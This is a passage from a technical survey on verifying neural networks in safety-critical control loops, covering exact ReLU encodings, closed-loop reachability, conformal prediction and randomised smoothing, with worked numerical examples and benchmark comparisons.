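For a ReLU network and a linear model of the grid, this maximum is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables can only be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit that can change sign gets a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1. If $z$ is the unit's input, with limits $l < 0 < u$, and $y$ is its output, the constraints are

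$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le ua, \qquad y \le z - l(1 - a)$$

The constraints force $y = z$ when $a$ is 1 and $y = 0$ when $a$ is 0, so the encoding is exact. If the solver allows $a$ to take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints become the triangle relaxation, which is faster to solve but may overestimate $V$.

The same approach can bound the distance between the predicted dispatch and the best one, or the extra cost of following the prediction. Because the best dispatch varies with demand, the program must also include the mathematical conditions that define it. These conditions make the program considerably larger, but they replace the table of reference answers that other whole-domain methods need.

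Random testing is particularly unreliable for this problem. Suppose a violation occurs only when demand at ten nodes is simultaneously in the highest tenth of its range. If the tests draw each demand independently and uniformly, each test has a $10^{-10}$ probability of finding the violation, and a million tests have about one chance in 10,000. In a real grid, a cold evening may raise demand everywhere at once, so this combination is much more common in operation than in the tests.

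Alternating-current grids are harder to verify because their equations aren't linear. α,β-CROWN solved most of the instances for such grids in the 2025 competition, but these results show only whether a violation stays below a preset tolerance. A grid operator needs to know the size of the worst violation to compare it with an operating limit. Azimian and colleagues' formulation returns a similar worst-case value, the largest error in estimated voltages.

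### Autoencoders after 2022

Pal and Johnson believed theirs was the first verification of an autoencoder, and they suggested variational autoencoders as a next step. The main research chapters of Pal's 2024 dissertation cover the original autoencoder study, with the same two measures, as well as the battery and engine models, audio classifiers, image networks and extensions to NNV, but none is about variational autoencoders.

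A variational autoencoder has a random step in the middle. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the decoder receives

$$z = \mu + \sigma\xi$$

where $\xi$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Because $\xi$ can take any value, however large, there may be no finite bound on the reconstruction. The simplest solution is to set $\xi$ to zero in operation. The network is then deterministic, and the usual methods apply.

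If the system needs the random step, the verifier can limit each $\xi$ to between −3 and 3, but the proof then covers only reconstructions for which every $\xi$ falls within those limits. With a code of 50 numbers, that is $0.9973^{50}$, or about 87 percent of reconstructions. Wider limits would cover more of them but make the bounds looser.

The autoencoder result is also difficult to extend from one signal to a whole operating domain, in this case because there are too many possible clean signals. Each signal has 100 samples, and dividing a 100-dimensional space into cells is impossible. The correct output is easy to specify, because it is the clean signal to which the verifier adds the fault. The verifier can treat the input and the correct output as functions of the same variables, so it needs no separate table of reference answers.

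The number of proofs could become manageable if a few physical quantities determine the clean signal. Suppose there are four, and dividing each into 20 intervals is fine enough. That gives 160,000 cells, and covering a spike at any of 100 positions in the signal requires 16 million proofs. At the fuel gauge's rate of 0.731 seconds per cell, they would take about 135 days on one computer, or less than a day and a half on 100. Each proof could well take longer for an autoencoder, because it has 100 outputs to bound. The engineer would also have to show that the four quantities describe every clean signal closely enough.

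## From a bounded output to a safe control loop

Even a proof for every clean signal and every spike would cover only the autoencoder's output. In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) point out that properties of a network are usually about its outputs, while properties of a control loop are about the states of the physical process. Those states depend on the dynamics of the process as well as the network.

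The loop also feeds the model's errors back into its input. A wrong reconstruction leads to a wrong command, which moves the process, and the sensor may then record a signal that the engineer didn't verify. In the pressure loop with a gain of 0.6, each step halves the deviation from the target and adds 0.6 times the model's error. Suppose the verifier has proved that the error is at most 0.05, but only for pressures within 0.05 of the target. From the edge of that range, the worst error moves the pressure to $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.055$ from the target. The proof doesn't cover that pressure, so the next error could be any size.

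If the proof covers all pressures within 0.06 of the target, the problem disappears, because even the worst error at a distance of 0.06 leaves the pressure 0.06 from the target. An output bound protects a loop only if it holds over an invariant set, which is a set of states that the loop cannot leave while the bound holds.

### Treating the error as a disturbance

The simpler way to prove a loop safe does not depend on how the model works. The engineer replaces the model's output with the true state plus an error, lets the error be any size up to ε at every moment, and proves that the controller keeps the system safe under the worst sequence of errors. The calculation of ε for the pressure loop was a small example.

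Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do this for nonlinear processes. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest failure, with negative values inside the failure region. If $x(\tau)$ is the state at time $\tau$ after a start from $x$ at time $t$, and there are no other disturbances, the method computes

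$$V(x,t) = \min_{e(\cdot)}\; \min_{t \le \tau \le T} l\bigl(x(\tau)\bigr)$$

The value of a state is the closest the process comes to failure by time $T$ if it starts there and meets the worst errors. Every state with a positive value is safe until $T$. The computer calculates these values backwards from $T$ on a grid of states.

In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second has to stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from camera images, and a simple formula turns both estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and repeated the proof with increasingly wide error limits. The proof succeeds for limits that contain up to 99.68 percent of the observed errors. At 99.7 percent, the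 worst errors can push the aircraft off the runway, although some other controller settings still keep it on.

The main weakness is the 0.32 percent of images for which the error falls outside the limits. If the camera delivers one image per second and the errors are independent, about 6 percent of 20-second runs contain at least one such error. Most of those runs may end safely, but the proof doesn't cover them. A verified output bound would close this gap for every input in its input set.

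The method is also conservative because it lets the error jump between extremes at every moment and be largest where it does the most damage, whereas a real model might be most accurate there. Lin and colleagues note that an engineer can always choose limits wide enough to contain every error in operation, but wider limits make the result more conservative. Some related methods build the error limit into a control barrier function, a function of the state that the controller must keep from falling below zero. If the limit is too wide, such a function might not exist.

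Their other example is a rover that avoids obstacles in the dark. The limit on its position error grows by 0.1 metres for every second since it last used its headlights, and the method calculates how long the rover can safely drive before switching them on again. A similar calculation could set the longest sensor dropout that an autoencoder may bridge. Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs of the rover with random errors from every state on the grid, but these missed many of the unsafe states that the calculation found.

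### Passing sets around the loop

Set propagation keeps the model in the calculation. It starts with a set of possible states and repeats one cycle for every control step:

1. Compute all the signals that the sensors can deliver from these states, including the faulty ones.
2. Pass the signals through the model, as for a single network, to get the possible outputs.
3. Pass the outputs through the controller to get the possible commands.
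4. Pass the states and commands through the equations of the process to get the possible next states.

The verifier checks the new set against the unsafe states and begins again. If the process runs in continuous time, the verifier also has to check the states between control steps.

The fourth step has to keep track of which command belongs to which state. Suppose the pressure is within 0.02 of its target and the model's error is at most 0.05. With plain intervals, the reading is within 0.07, the command is within 0.042, and the next pressure is within $1.1 \times 0.02 + 0.042 = 0.064$. But the controller pushes against the deviation, so the two terms partly cancel, and the true limit is $0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.04$. The interval calculation turns a deviation $r$ into $1.7r + 0.03$, while the true worst case is $0.5r + 0.03$:

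| Control step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True limit | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| Interval limit | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.139 | 0.266 | 0.482 | 0.850 |

The loop never exceeds 0.06, but the intervals exceed it after one step. A star set or zonotope gives the true limits here because the loop is linear and the set keeps the same weights through the whole cycle.

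A nonlinear process bends the set into a shape that no star set or zonotope can describe exactly. The verifier then encloses it in a simpler shape, which adds states the process cannot reach, and the next cycle starts from those states too. The resulting buildup of error is called the wrapping effect. For example, suppose a process rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at every step, and the verifier encloses each result in an upright square. The side of the enclosing square grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ per step, so after ten steps it is 32 times too long, although the true set hasn't grown.

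Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV on a rover that drives towards an obstacle, using the same estimation error limits for both. NNV enclosed the set in a box after each step. The region NNV marked as unsafe had 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of the region their method marked, and the ratio grew with the time horizon. In three dimensions, 3.2 times the volume corresponds to about 1.5 times the width. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and their method took about 27 seconds on a GPU.

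To do this, their method needs a grid, which has a million states in three dimensions but would need $10^{12}$ in six. Set propagation scales better to many dimensions and can use the verifier's information about the model. It gives a tighter result than the disturbance method only if this information tightens the result more than the enclosures loosen it.

### One spike in 100 reconstructions

Pal and Johnson use separate segments of 100 samples. If a controller received its data this way, a spike would affect only one reconstruction, but the controller would have to wait for each segment to fill, and by then the first sample would be 99 steps old. A controller that needs a new value at every step would more likely use a sliding window, which drops the oldest sample and adds the newest each time.

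A spike enters a sliding window of 100 samples at position 100, moves down one position at each step, and leaves after position 1, so it is part of the autoencoder's input for 100 consecutive reconstructions. If the controller uses only the newest value of each reconstruction, the verifier has to bound that value for each of the 100 spike positions, because a proof for one position covers only one of those steps.

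The errors can also add up. In the pressure loop, a single error of 0.1 moves the pressure 0.06 away from its target, the most the limit allows, and the deviation then halves at every step. If the same spike causes an error of 0.1 in the same direction in every reconstruction, the deviation grows from 0.06 to 0.09, then 0.105, and approaches 0.12, twice the limit. An engineer therefore cannot allow a larger error for spikes just because they are rare and brief.

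Longer windows are also more likely to contain two or more spikes, and a proof for single spikes doesn't apply to those windows. If each sample independently has a 1 percent chance of a spike, about 26 percent of windows contain two or more. If the chance is 0.1 percent, about 0.5 percent do.

For set propagation, the last 100 samples become part of the state of the loop. Moving the window is linear, so a star set can represent it exactly. The verifier should use the same weight for the spike in all 100 windows, since treating it as a new fault each time would let its size change from step to step. The true pressure also changes once the controller reacts to the first affected reconstruction, and this changes the samples that enter the window afterwards. Verifying 100 windows cut from a recording would miss this effect.

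### What current tools can verify

The broadest test of closed-loop tools is a yearly friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, whose category for neural networks complements VNN-COMP. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, the same ones as in 2025. All tools ran on the same hardware. The table lists the running times for some of the benchmarks, with a dash where a tool has no result:

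| Benchmark | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.12 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | Not proved | – | Not proved | – |

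In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front suddenly brakes, and all four tools prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The run time for immrax isn't comparable with the others, because immrax models the network as updating its command continuously, while the other tools hold each command for 0.1 seconds. This difference can also change the result. On a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools prove the requirement, but immrax finds a violation under continuous control. A proof for an autoencoder loop therefore has to use the real sampling interval and include any computing delay.

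The quadrotor is harder because it has 12 states. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. The docking problem remains unsolved because its speed limit is a nonlinear function of position.

Frequent control steps also make verification harder. A benchmark with a pole balanced on a cart has 500 steps in ten seconds, and CORA verified it only with the starting ranges shrunk to 40 percent of their width. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that so many steps make the computed sets more conservative. Training the network on sets of uncertain states can make verification much faster. On the navigation task, CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a network trained this way, compared with 412 seconds for one trained in the ordinary way.

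In all 12 benchmarks, the neural network is the controller and receives the state of the process directly, with no learned estimator in between. The cruise control network, for instance, receives the true distance to the car in front. The benchmark results show that tools can pass sets through a small network and a process 50 times in a few seconds, but they are only indirect evidence about a loop with an autoencoder.

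The autoencoder's inputs are a bigger obstacle than its size. Pal and Johnson's autoencoder has 400 units in all, and the competition's networks have up to about a thousand. But the autoencoder has 100 inputs, while those networks have at most 12, and in a sliding window each input comes from a different time. If the controller were also a network, every cycle would pass through two learned models. Adding an autoencoder to the distance signal of the cruise control benchmark would be a useful next test.

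### Loops with a learned estimator

Research on control loops with learned estimators has concentrated on cameras and other rich sensors. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, combine a bounded-error model of perception with set propagation. They measure the estimator's errors in recorded runs, rather than analysing the estimator itself, and use conformal prediction to turn these errors into an interval with a stated probability of containing the next error. The set propagation then treats the error as a disturbance within that interval.

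Because the interval depends on the state, the method is less pessimistic than one that uses a single ε. In the first example, a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to gain momentum on the opposite slope. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and a second network controls the thrust. Blurred images make the estimates much worse at some positions than at others, so the method divides the track into regions with separate error limits.

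With seven regions, the widths of the computed sets over 90 steps add up to 4.360, about 21 percent less than the 5.508 for the best version of an earlier method whose limits vary with time. However, the proof took 256 hours instead of 48. Much of the extra time comes from having to follow each region separately when a set overlaps several. With only two or three regions, the sets were larger than those of the earlier method.

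The guarantee is statistical and covers 95 percent of runs, so one run in 20 may contain an error outside the limits. It also requires new runs to resemble the recorded ones. The network had not trained on blurred images, but the runs used to set the limits had the same kind of blur as the test runs. A different disturbance in operation could produce larger errors.

A generative model can stand in for the sensor instead. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains that this is done because there is no established way to describe mathematically all the images a system might encounter. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to produce the runway images a taxiing aircraft's camera would capture. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position across the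 runway, its heading, and two random numbers for other variations, such as whether a centreline marking is visible. Joining the generator to the network that estimates position and heading gives one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering commands over all the images the generator could produce there, and the equations of motion gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrinks to a region near the centre of the runway and stops changing after 16 seconds. This set is invariant, so the result holds for any length of time, whereas the competition's proofs end after a few seconds.

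The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the proof may not cover rain or a different time of day. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one, and most were close. But they narrowed the range of the two random numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the extremes produced unrealistic images, which reduced the set of images the proof covers.

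If engineers have equations for the process and the sensor, they may not need a learned generator to verify an autoencoder for sensor signals. The equations give the last 100 samples for any history of the process, and a spike adds one more direction to the star set. The proof then depends on the accuracy of the equations, which engineers can check against measurements.

An error contract splits the proof into two parts. One part shows that the loop is safe as long as the model's error stays within a limit that may depend on the state, and the other shows that the model respects this limit. For the pressure loop, the next deviation must satisfy $0.5|x| + 0.6|e| \le 0.06$, so the contract is

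$$|e| \le 0.1 - \tfrac{5}{6}|x|$$

The model is allowed an error of 0.1 when the pressure is on target, but only 0.05 when the pressure is 0.06 away. A single error bound ε for all states would have to be 0.05. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) cites work on such "perception contracts", including an application to swarms that use cameras to keep formation.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used a related division for an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint from camera images. They recorded the values at one layer inside the network for all the training images, enclosed them in a polyhedron, and verified only the layers after it. The proof assumes that the values stay inside the polyhedron in operation, and a monitor has to raise a warning when they don't. Under this assumption, they proved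 that when the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left, but they could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on.

A second network classifies whether the road in an image bends to the right, so the proof may not cover images that this network misclassifies. The proof also covers only the perception network. Someone would still have to show that a car stays on the road when its waypoints meet the proven condition. That condition only rules out a sharp turn in the wrong direction, which is probably too weak to keep the car on the road.

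## Statistical bounds where proof does not reach

A verifier can prove only what follows from the network's weights, the input set and any equations the engineer supplies. For the fuel gauge and the power grid, equations linked the sensor readings to the true value. Many quantities that learned models estimate have no such formula. A battery's remaining charge, for example, depends on its age, its temperature and its past use, and no sensor measures it directly. A proof can show how far the estimate moves when a sensor is noisy, but engineers have to use measurements to estimate the other part of the error budget, which is the model's error on clean inputs.

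Large models are a separate problem. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that label every pixel of an image. NNV's deterministic analysis ran out of time or memory on the paper's input sets, even when analysing only a small substitute for each network. Statistical methods can handle both problems, but they cover most inputs rather than all.

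### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and $n$ calibration examples that played no part in the training. The engineer must know their true values, perhaps from a laboratory instrument. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on every calibration example and record the error $|f(x_i) - y_i|$.
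2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a miss rate $\alpha$ and take the error $q$ at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In operation, use the interval $f(x) \pm q$.

The method assumes that the calibration errors and the next error are exchangeable, meaning that every order of these $n+1$ errors is equally likely. The next error is therefore equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. It is at most $q$ if it takes one of the lowest $k$ ranks, so the probability that it is at most $q$ is at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. The argument doesn't depend on the network's structure or the shape of the error distribution.

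The interval is finite only if $k$ is no larger than $n$, which requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration errors:

| Coverage | Fewest calibration errors | Expected misses per hour at ten decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3,600 |
| 99% | 99 | 360 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 36 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 3.6 |

*PCA-DDReach* (2025) describes the method as data-efficient, which is fair for 90 percent coverage but less so for the levels a controller needs. With exactly 999 errors, $q$ is the largest of them, so one bad recording can set the width of every interval.

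The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so coverage could be 99.99 percent in steady running and only 95 percent during rapid changes, if rapid changes are rare enough. It also averages over possible calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. Hashemi and colleagues therefore use a two-level guarantee, which gives the confidence that a particular calibration set achieves the stated coverage. If $q$ is the largest of $n$ independent errors, this confidence is $1 - (1-\alpha)^n$. For 999 errors and 99.9 percent coverage, it is only 63 percent. Raising it to 95 percent requires 2,995 errors.

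### From misses to dangerous failures

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, limits the rate of dangerous failures in safety functions that operate continuously. The limit is $10^{-5}$ per hour at the lowest of its four integrity levels and $10^{-8}$ per hour at the highest. At ten predictions per second, intervals with 99.9 percent coverage have 36 expected misses per hour, which is 3.6 million times the limit for the lowest level.

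More calibration data cannot realistically close this gap. At ten decisions a second, achieving an expected miss rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour would require about 3.6 billion calibration errors, or 11 years of recording. A rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour would require more than 11,000 years of recording.

A miss means only that the error was larger than $q$, so it is not necessarily a dangerous failure. If $q$ is 0.04 and the permissible deviation is 0.05, an error of 0.045 is a miss but causes no harm. In the pressure loop, even a single error of 0.1 is tolerable if the pressure is on target.

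But conformal prediction does not limit how large the misses are or how closely they cluster. The 36 misses could occur minutes apart or in one burst of 3.6 seconds, long enough for errors that are harmless on their own to push the pressure past its limit. To claim $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, the engineer would have to show that no more than one miss in 3.6 million leads to a dangerous failure.

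### Feedback, wear and faults

Exchangeability fails easily in a control loop. If the engineer records the calibration errors while a conventional sensor controls the process, the process will visit different states once the learned model takes over. The calibration runs therefore have to use the final model and controller, and changing either requires a new calibration.

Errors close together in time also resemble each other. At ten decisions a second, 999 errors cover only about 100 seconds, which may represent a single operating condition. A common remedy for time series is to take one score per run, such as the largest error. The guarantee then covers whole runs, like the 95 percent guarantee for the hill-climbing car, and the runs, rather than the individual errors, have to be exchangeable. Coverage of 99.9 percent then requires at least 999 runs.

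Wear changes the errors after calibration. Suppose that at calibration the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. An interval that covers 99.9 percent of them then has a half-width of about 0.033. If a drifting sensor shifts every error by 0.01, the miss rate rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, or about 400 misses per hour. If the standard deviation doubles instead, the miss rate rises to 10 percent.

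Average coverage can hide failures on rare faults. If one calibration input in 2,000 contains a spike, a 99.9 percent interval can fail on every input with a spike and still achieve its stated coverage. An engineer who needs a guarantee for spikes has to calibrate separately on inputs with spikes whose sizes and positions resemble those in operation.

One response is to allow for a limited change in advance. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses this approach, called robust conformal inference, in reachability analysis. If the probability of any event differs by at most $\tau$ between calibration and operation, the miss rate in operation is at most $\alpha + \tau$. To limit this rate to 0.1 percent when $\tau$ is 0.05 percent, the engineer calibrates for 0.05 percent, which takes at least 1,999 errors. If $\tau$ is 0.1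 percent or more, no finite interval can guarantee that limit. The engineer also has to justify $\tau$, and calibration data alone cannot show how much the plant will change later.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the interval during operation instead. It replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with a level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every decision:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

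Here $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next interval. Over $T$ decisions, the observed miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$, even if the errors are not exchangeable.

This result is weaker than it looks. With $\alpha$ at 0.001 and $\gamma$ at 0.005, the formula guarantees a miss rate below 0.2 percent only after about 200,000 decisions, or 5.6 hours. A single miss also lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.001 to about −0.004, and a negative level makes the interval infinitely wide. Each later decision raises the level by only 0.000005, so the interval stays infinite for about 80 seconds. Measured coverage of 99.9 percent therefore means little unless the interval widths are also reported. The method also requires the true value after each decision to determine whether the interval missed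 it. An autoencoder that repairs a faulty pressure signal usually has no such feedback, because the faulty sensor was the source of the true value.

### Conformal reachability in NNV

NNV can apply conformal prediction to a network's outputs. The engineer chooses a probability distribution over the input set, for example spikes with random sizes and positions, and runs the network on a random sample. Conformal prediction then gives a set that contains a stated share of the outputs. The calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable because they come from the same chosen distribution.

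The simplest form puts a box around the outputs, which is loose when there are many outputs. An earlier method by some of the same researchers trains a small ReLU network $g$ to imitate the large network $f$. NNV computes a deterministic reachable set for $g$, and conformal prediction bounds the difference $f - g$. Enlarging the reachable set by this bound gives a set for $f$. This set is tighter than the box because the differences are usually much smaller than the outputs.

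However, the small network may approximate the large one poorly, and its reachable set can be too hard to compute. Hashemi and colleagues replace it with a clipping block attached to the end of the original network. They enclose sampled outputs in a convex hull and use this hull as the reachable set of the clipped network. Conformal prediction then accounts for outputs that clipping would change. This method avoids training a second network and allows faults that affect the whole input.

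In this method, the input and the calibration sample are random. The proof shows that, with a stated confidence, the set contains at least a stated share of the outputs. For example, with 8,000 samples and the second-largest score as the limit, the set covers at least 99.9 percent of outputs with 99.7 percent confidence.

If an autoencoder has 100 outputs and each has its own interval with 99.9 percent coverage, the guaranteed probability that all 100 intervals hold at once is only 90 percent. Using the largest error in each reconstruction as a single score avoids this loss.

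The set can still leave out the worst case. Suppose spike sizes are uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, and the network fails only for sizes between 0.1998 and 0.2. On average, one spike in 2,000 falls in that range, so a set with 99.9 percent coverage can exclude every failure. A deterministic bound would include them all. Kaulen and colleagues note that NNV's conformal option scales to larger networks but provides only probabilistic guarantees, so anyone relying on an NNV result has to check which option produced it.

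### Proved limits on a probability

If the engineer knows the distribution of the inputs, a verifier can prove limits on the probability of a safe output without relying on random samples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume normally distributed inputs and divide the input space into boxes. CROWN tries to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The probability of an input falling in a box follows from the normal distribution, so adding up the boxes gives

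$$\sum_{\text{safe boxes}} P(H) \;\le\; P(\text{safe}) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{unsafe boxes}} P(H)$$

The gap between the limits is the total probability of the undecided boxes. The method repeatedly splits the undecided box with the highest probability. Random samples help it place the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. A bad sample can widen the gap but can't make the limits wrong, because CROWN checks every box.

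Li and colleagues tested the method on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with five inputs, and on networks that land a rocket, with nine. They compared it with ProbStar, a tool that attaches probabilities to star sets. The table gives the width of the proved range and the running time with parallel computing:

| Test | Li and colleagues | ProbStar |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, network 1-6 | 0.015 in 47 s | 0.063 in 316 s |
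| Collision avoidance, network 3-7 | 0.076 in 386 s | 0.086 in 465 s |
| Rocket lander, network 1, left tilt | 0.079 in 13 s | 0.357 in 117 s |
| Rocket lander, network 0, right tilt | 0.652 in 34 s | 0.715 in 141 s |

The best result proves that the output is safe with a probability of at least 0.985. That still allows up to 1.5 percent of outputs to be unsafe, or about 550 per hour at ten decisions a second. The last result leaves 65 percent of the probability undecided and is practically useless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The method would therefore suit a single spike at a known position much better than independent noise on all 100 samples of a signal.

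Here only the input is random, and the bounds on the probability are proved. The bounds depend entirely on the assumed distribution, and a normal distribution is least likely to fit the rare, large disturbances that matter most for safety.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, give up certainty about each box in exchange for speed. Finding exactly which inputs produce a given output is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. Their method accepts a box if $n$ random inputs from it all pass, where

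$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}$$

At least a fraction $R$ of the box is then safe, with confidence $1-\delta$. Showing that 99.9 percent of the box is safe with 95 percent confidence requires $n = 2{,}995$, the same as in the conformal calculation above. Up to 0.1 percent of an accepted box may still be unsafe, whereas a box that CROWN has proved safe contains no unsafe inputs.

Recurrent networks add another uncertainty, because their output depends on a hidden state that summarises earlier inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates how often such a network violates a requirement, to within a chosen error and with a chosen confidence. The method uses a trained classifier to identify which hidden states can occur in operation, so the estimate can leave out real states that the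 classifier wrongly rejects. For a network that produces ten outputs per second, an estimate accurate to within 0.01 cannot distinguish one that never fails from one that fails 360 times per hour.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the model that the system uses. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original model on each noisy copy, and outputs an average:

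$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x + e)], \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A small fault in $x$ changes the distribution of the noisy copies only slightly, which limits how far $g$ can move. According to *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026), the main advantage of randomized smoothing is that the original model needs no retraining.

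For regression, the mean gives weak limits because a few extreme outputs can shift it a long way. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, therefore use the median. If $h_p(x)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy outputs lies, then for every fault $d$ with a Euclidean length below $r$,

$$h_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; h_{0.5}(x+d) \;\le\; h_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x)$$

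where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With $\sigma$ and $r$ both at 0.1, the limits are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. If these are 0.68 and 0.73, no fault shorter than 0.1 can move the median outside that range.

Measuring faults by Euclidean length works well for spikes. A spike of size 0.09 has a length of 0.09 wherever it occurs, so one certificate covers all 100 positions in the signal. When noise affects every sample, its length is much larger than the error in each one. If all 100 samples are wrong by 0.01, the length is 0.1. The engineer can also calculate the limits around the faulty signal. If the clean signal is within the radius of the faulty one, these limits contain the value that the smoothed model would have output without the fault.

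The randomness comes from noise that the engineer adds, while the fault can be the worst one within the radius. The certificate proves, with a stated confidence, that no fault within that radius moves the smoothed output beyond the limits. It doesn't show that the output is close to the true value.

Chiang and colleagues tested median smoothing on a network that draws boxes around objects in images, using 2,000 noisy copies per image and limits that each hold with 99.999 percent confidence. Smoothing lowered average precision, a combined measure of missed objects and false detections, from 48.7 to about 32 percent. Under attack, they could guarantee only about 4 percent. One attack reduced the share of objects found by 1.1 percentage points, so the guarantee is probably very loose.

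Pal and Johnson's autoencoder is small enough to run 2,000 times per decision. Those runs take roughly 50 million multiplications in total, which an ordinary processor can do in well under a tenth of a second. A large network would need much more computation.

Later work defines the guarantee through probabilities. Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the engineer choose the probability $P$ of a valid output. If a share $p$ of the noisy outputs is valid without a fault, the certified radius of the unsmoothed model is

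$$r = \sigma\,\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(P)\bigr)$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.1, a guarantee of 99.9 percent against faults up to 0.1 requires about 99.998 percent of the noisy outputs to be valid without a fault. Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues lower this requirement in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* by discarding the highest and lowest outputs before averaging. Suppose 90 percent of the noisy outputs are valid and the model runs 50 times. If invalid outputs can be arbitrarily large, the plain mean is certain to be valid only when all 50 outputs are valid, which has a probability of 0.5 percent. Discarding the ten highest and ten lowest outputs raises the guaranteed probability of a valid mean to 99 percent.

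Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, object that these two methods centre the valid range on the original model's output, although the system uses the smoothed one. Their certificate limits how far the smoothed mean can move. If $C$ is the variance of the noisy outputs and ε the permitted movement, the simplest version has the radius

$$r = \sigma \sqrt{\ln\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{C}\right)}$$

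With $\sigma$ at 0.1, ε at 0.05 and an output standard deviation of 0.02, the radius is 0.14. A second version also uses the slope of the smoothed model. If the model is linear with a slope of 0.2, the slope accounts for all the variance, and the radius rises to 0.25, which is the exact value.

In a test of predicting the rotation of handwritten digits, the version with the slope had an average radius of 0.210, compared with 0.120 for the method that discards extreme outputs. But the slope version's confidence intervals are only approximate for a finite number of samples. Zhang and Frank tested 100 of their certificates by searching for faults that broke them, and two failed. For one of these, the certified radius was more than twice the radius at which the search found a fault. They attribute both failures to estimation error. The percentile limits of median smoothing use exact binomial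 probabilities, so their stated confidence holds for any number of samples. This makes them the better choice for a safety argument, even if the certified radius is smaller.

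## Checking the model while it runs

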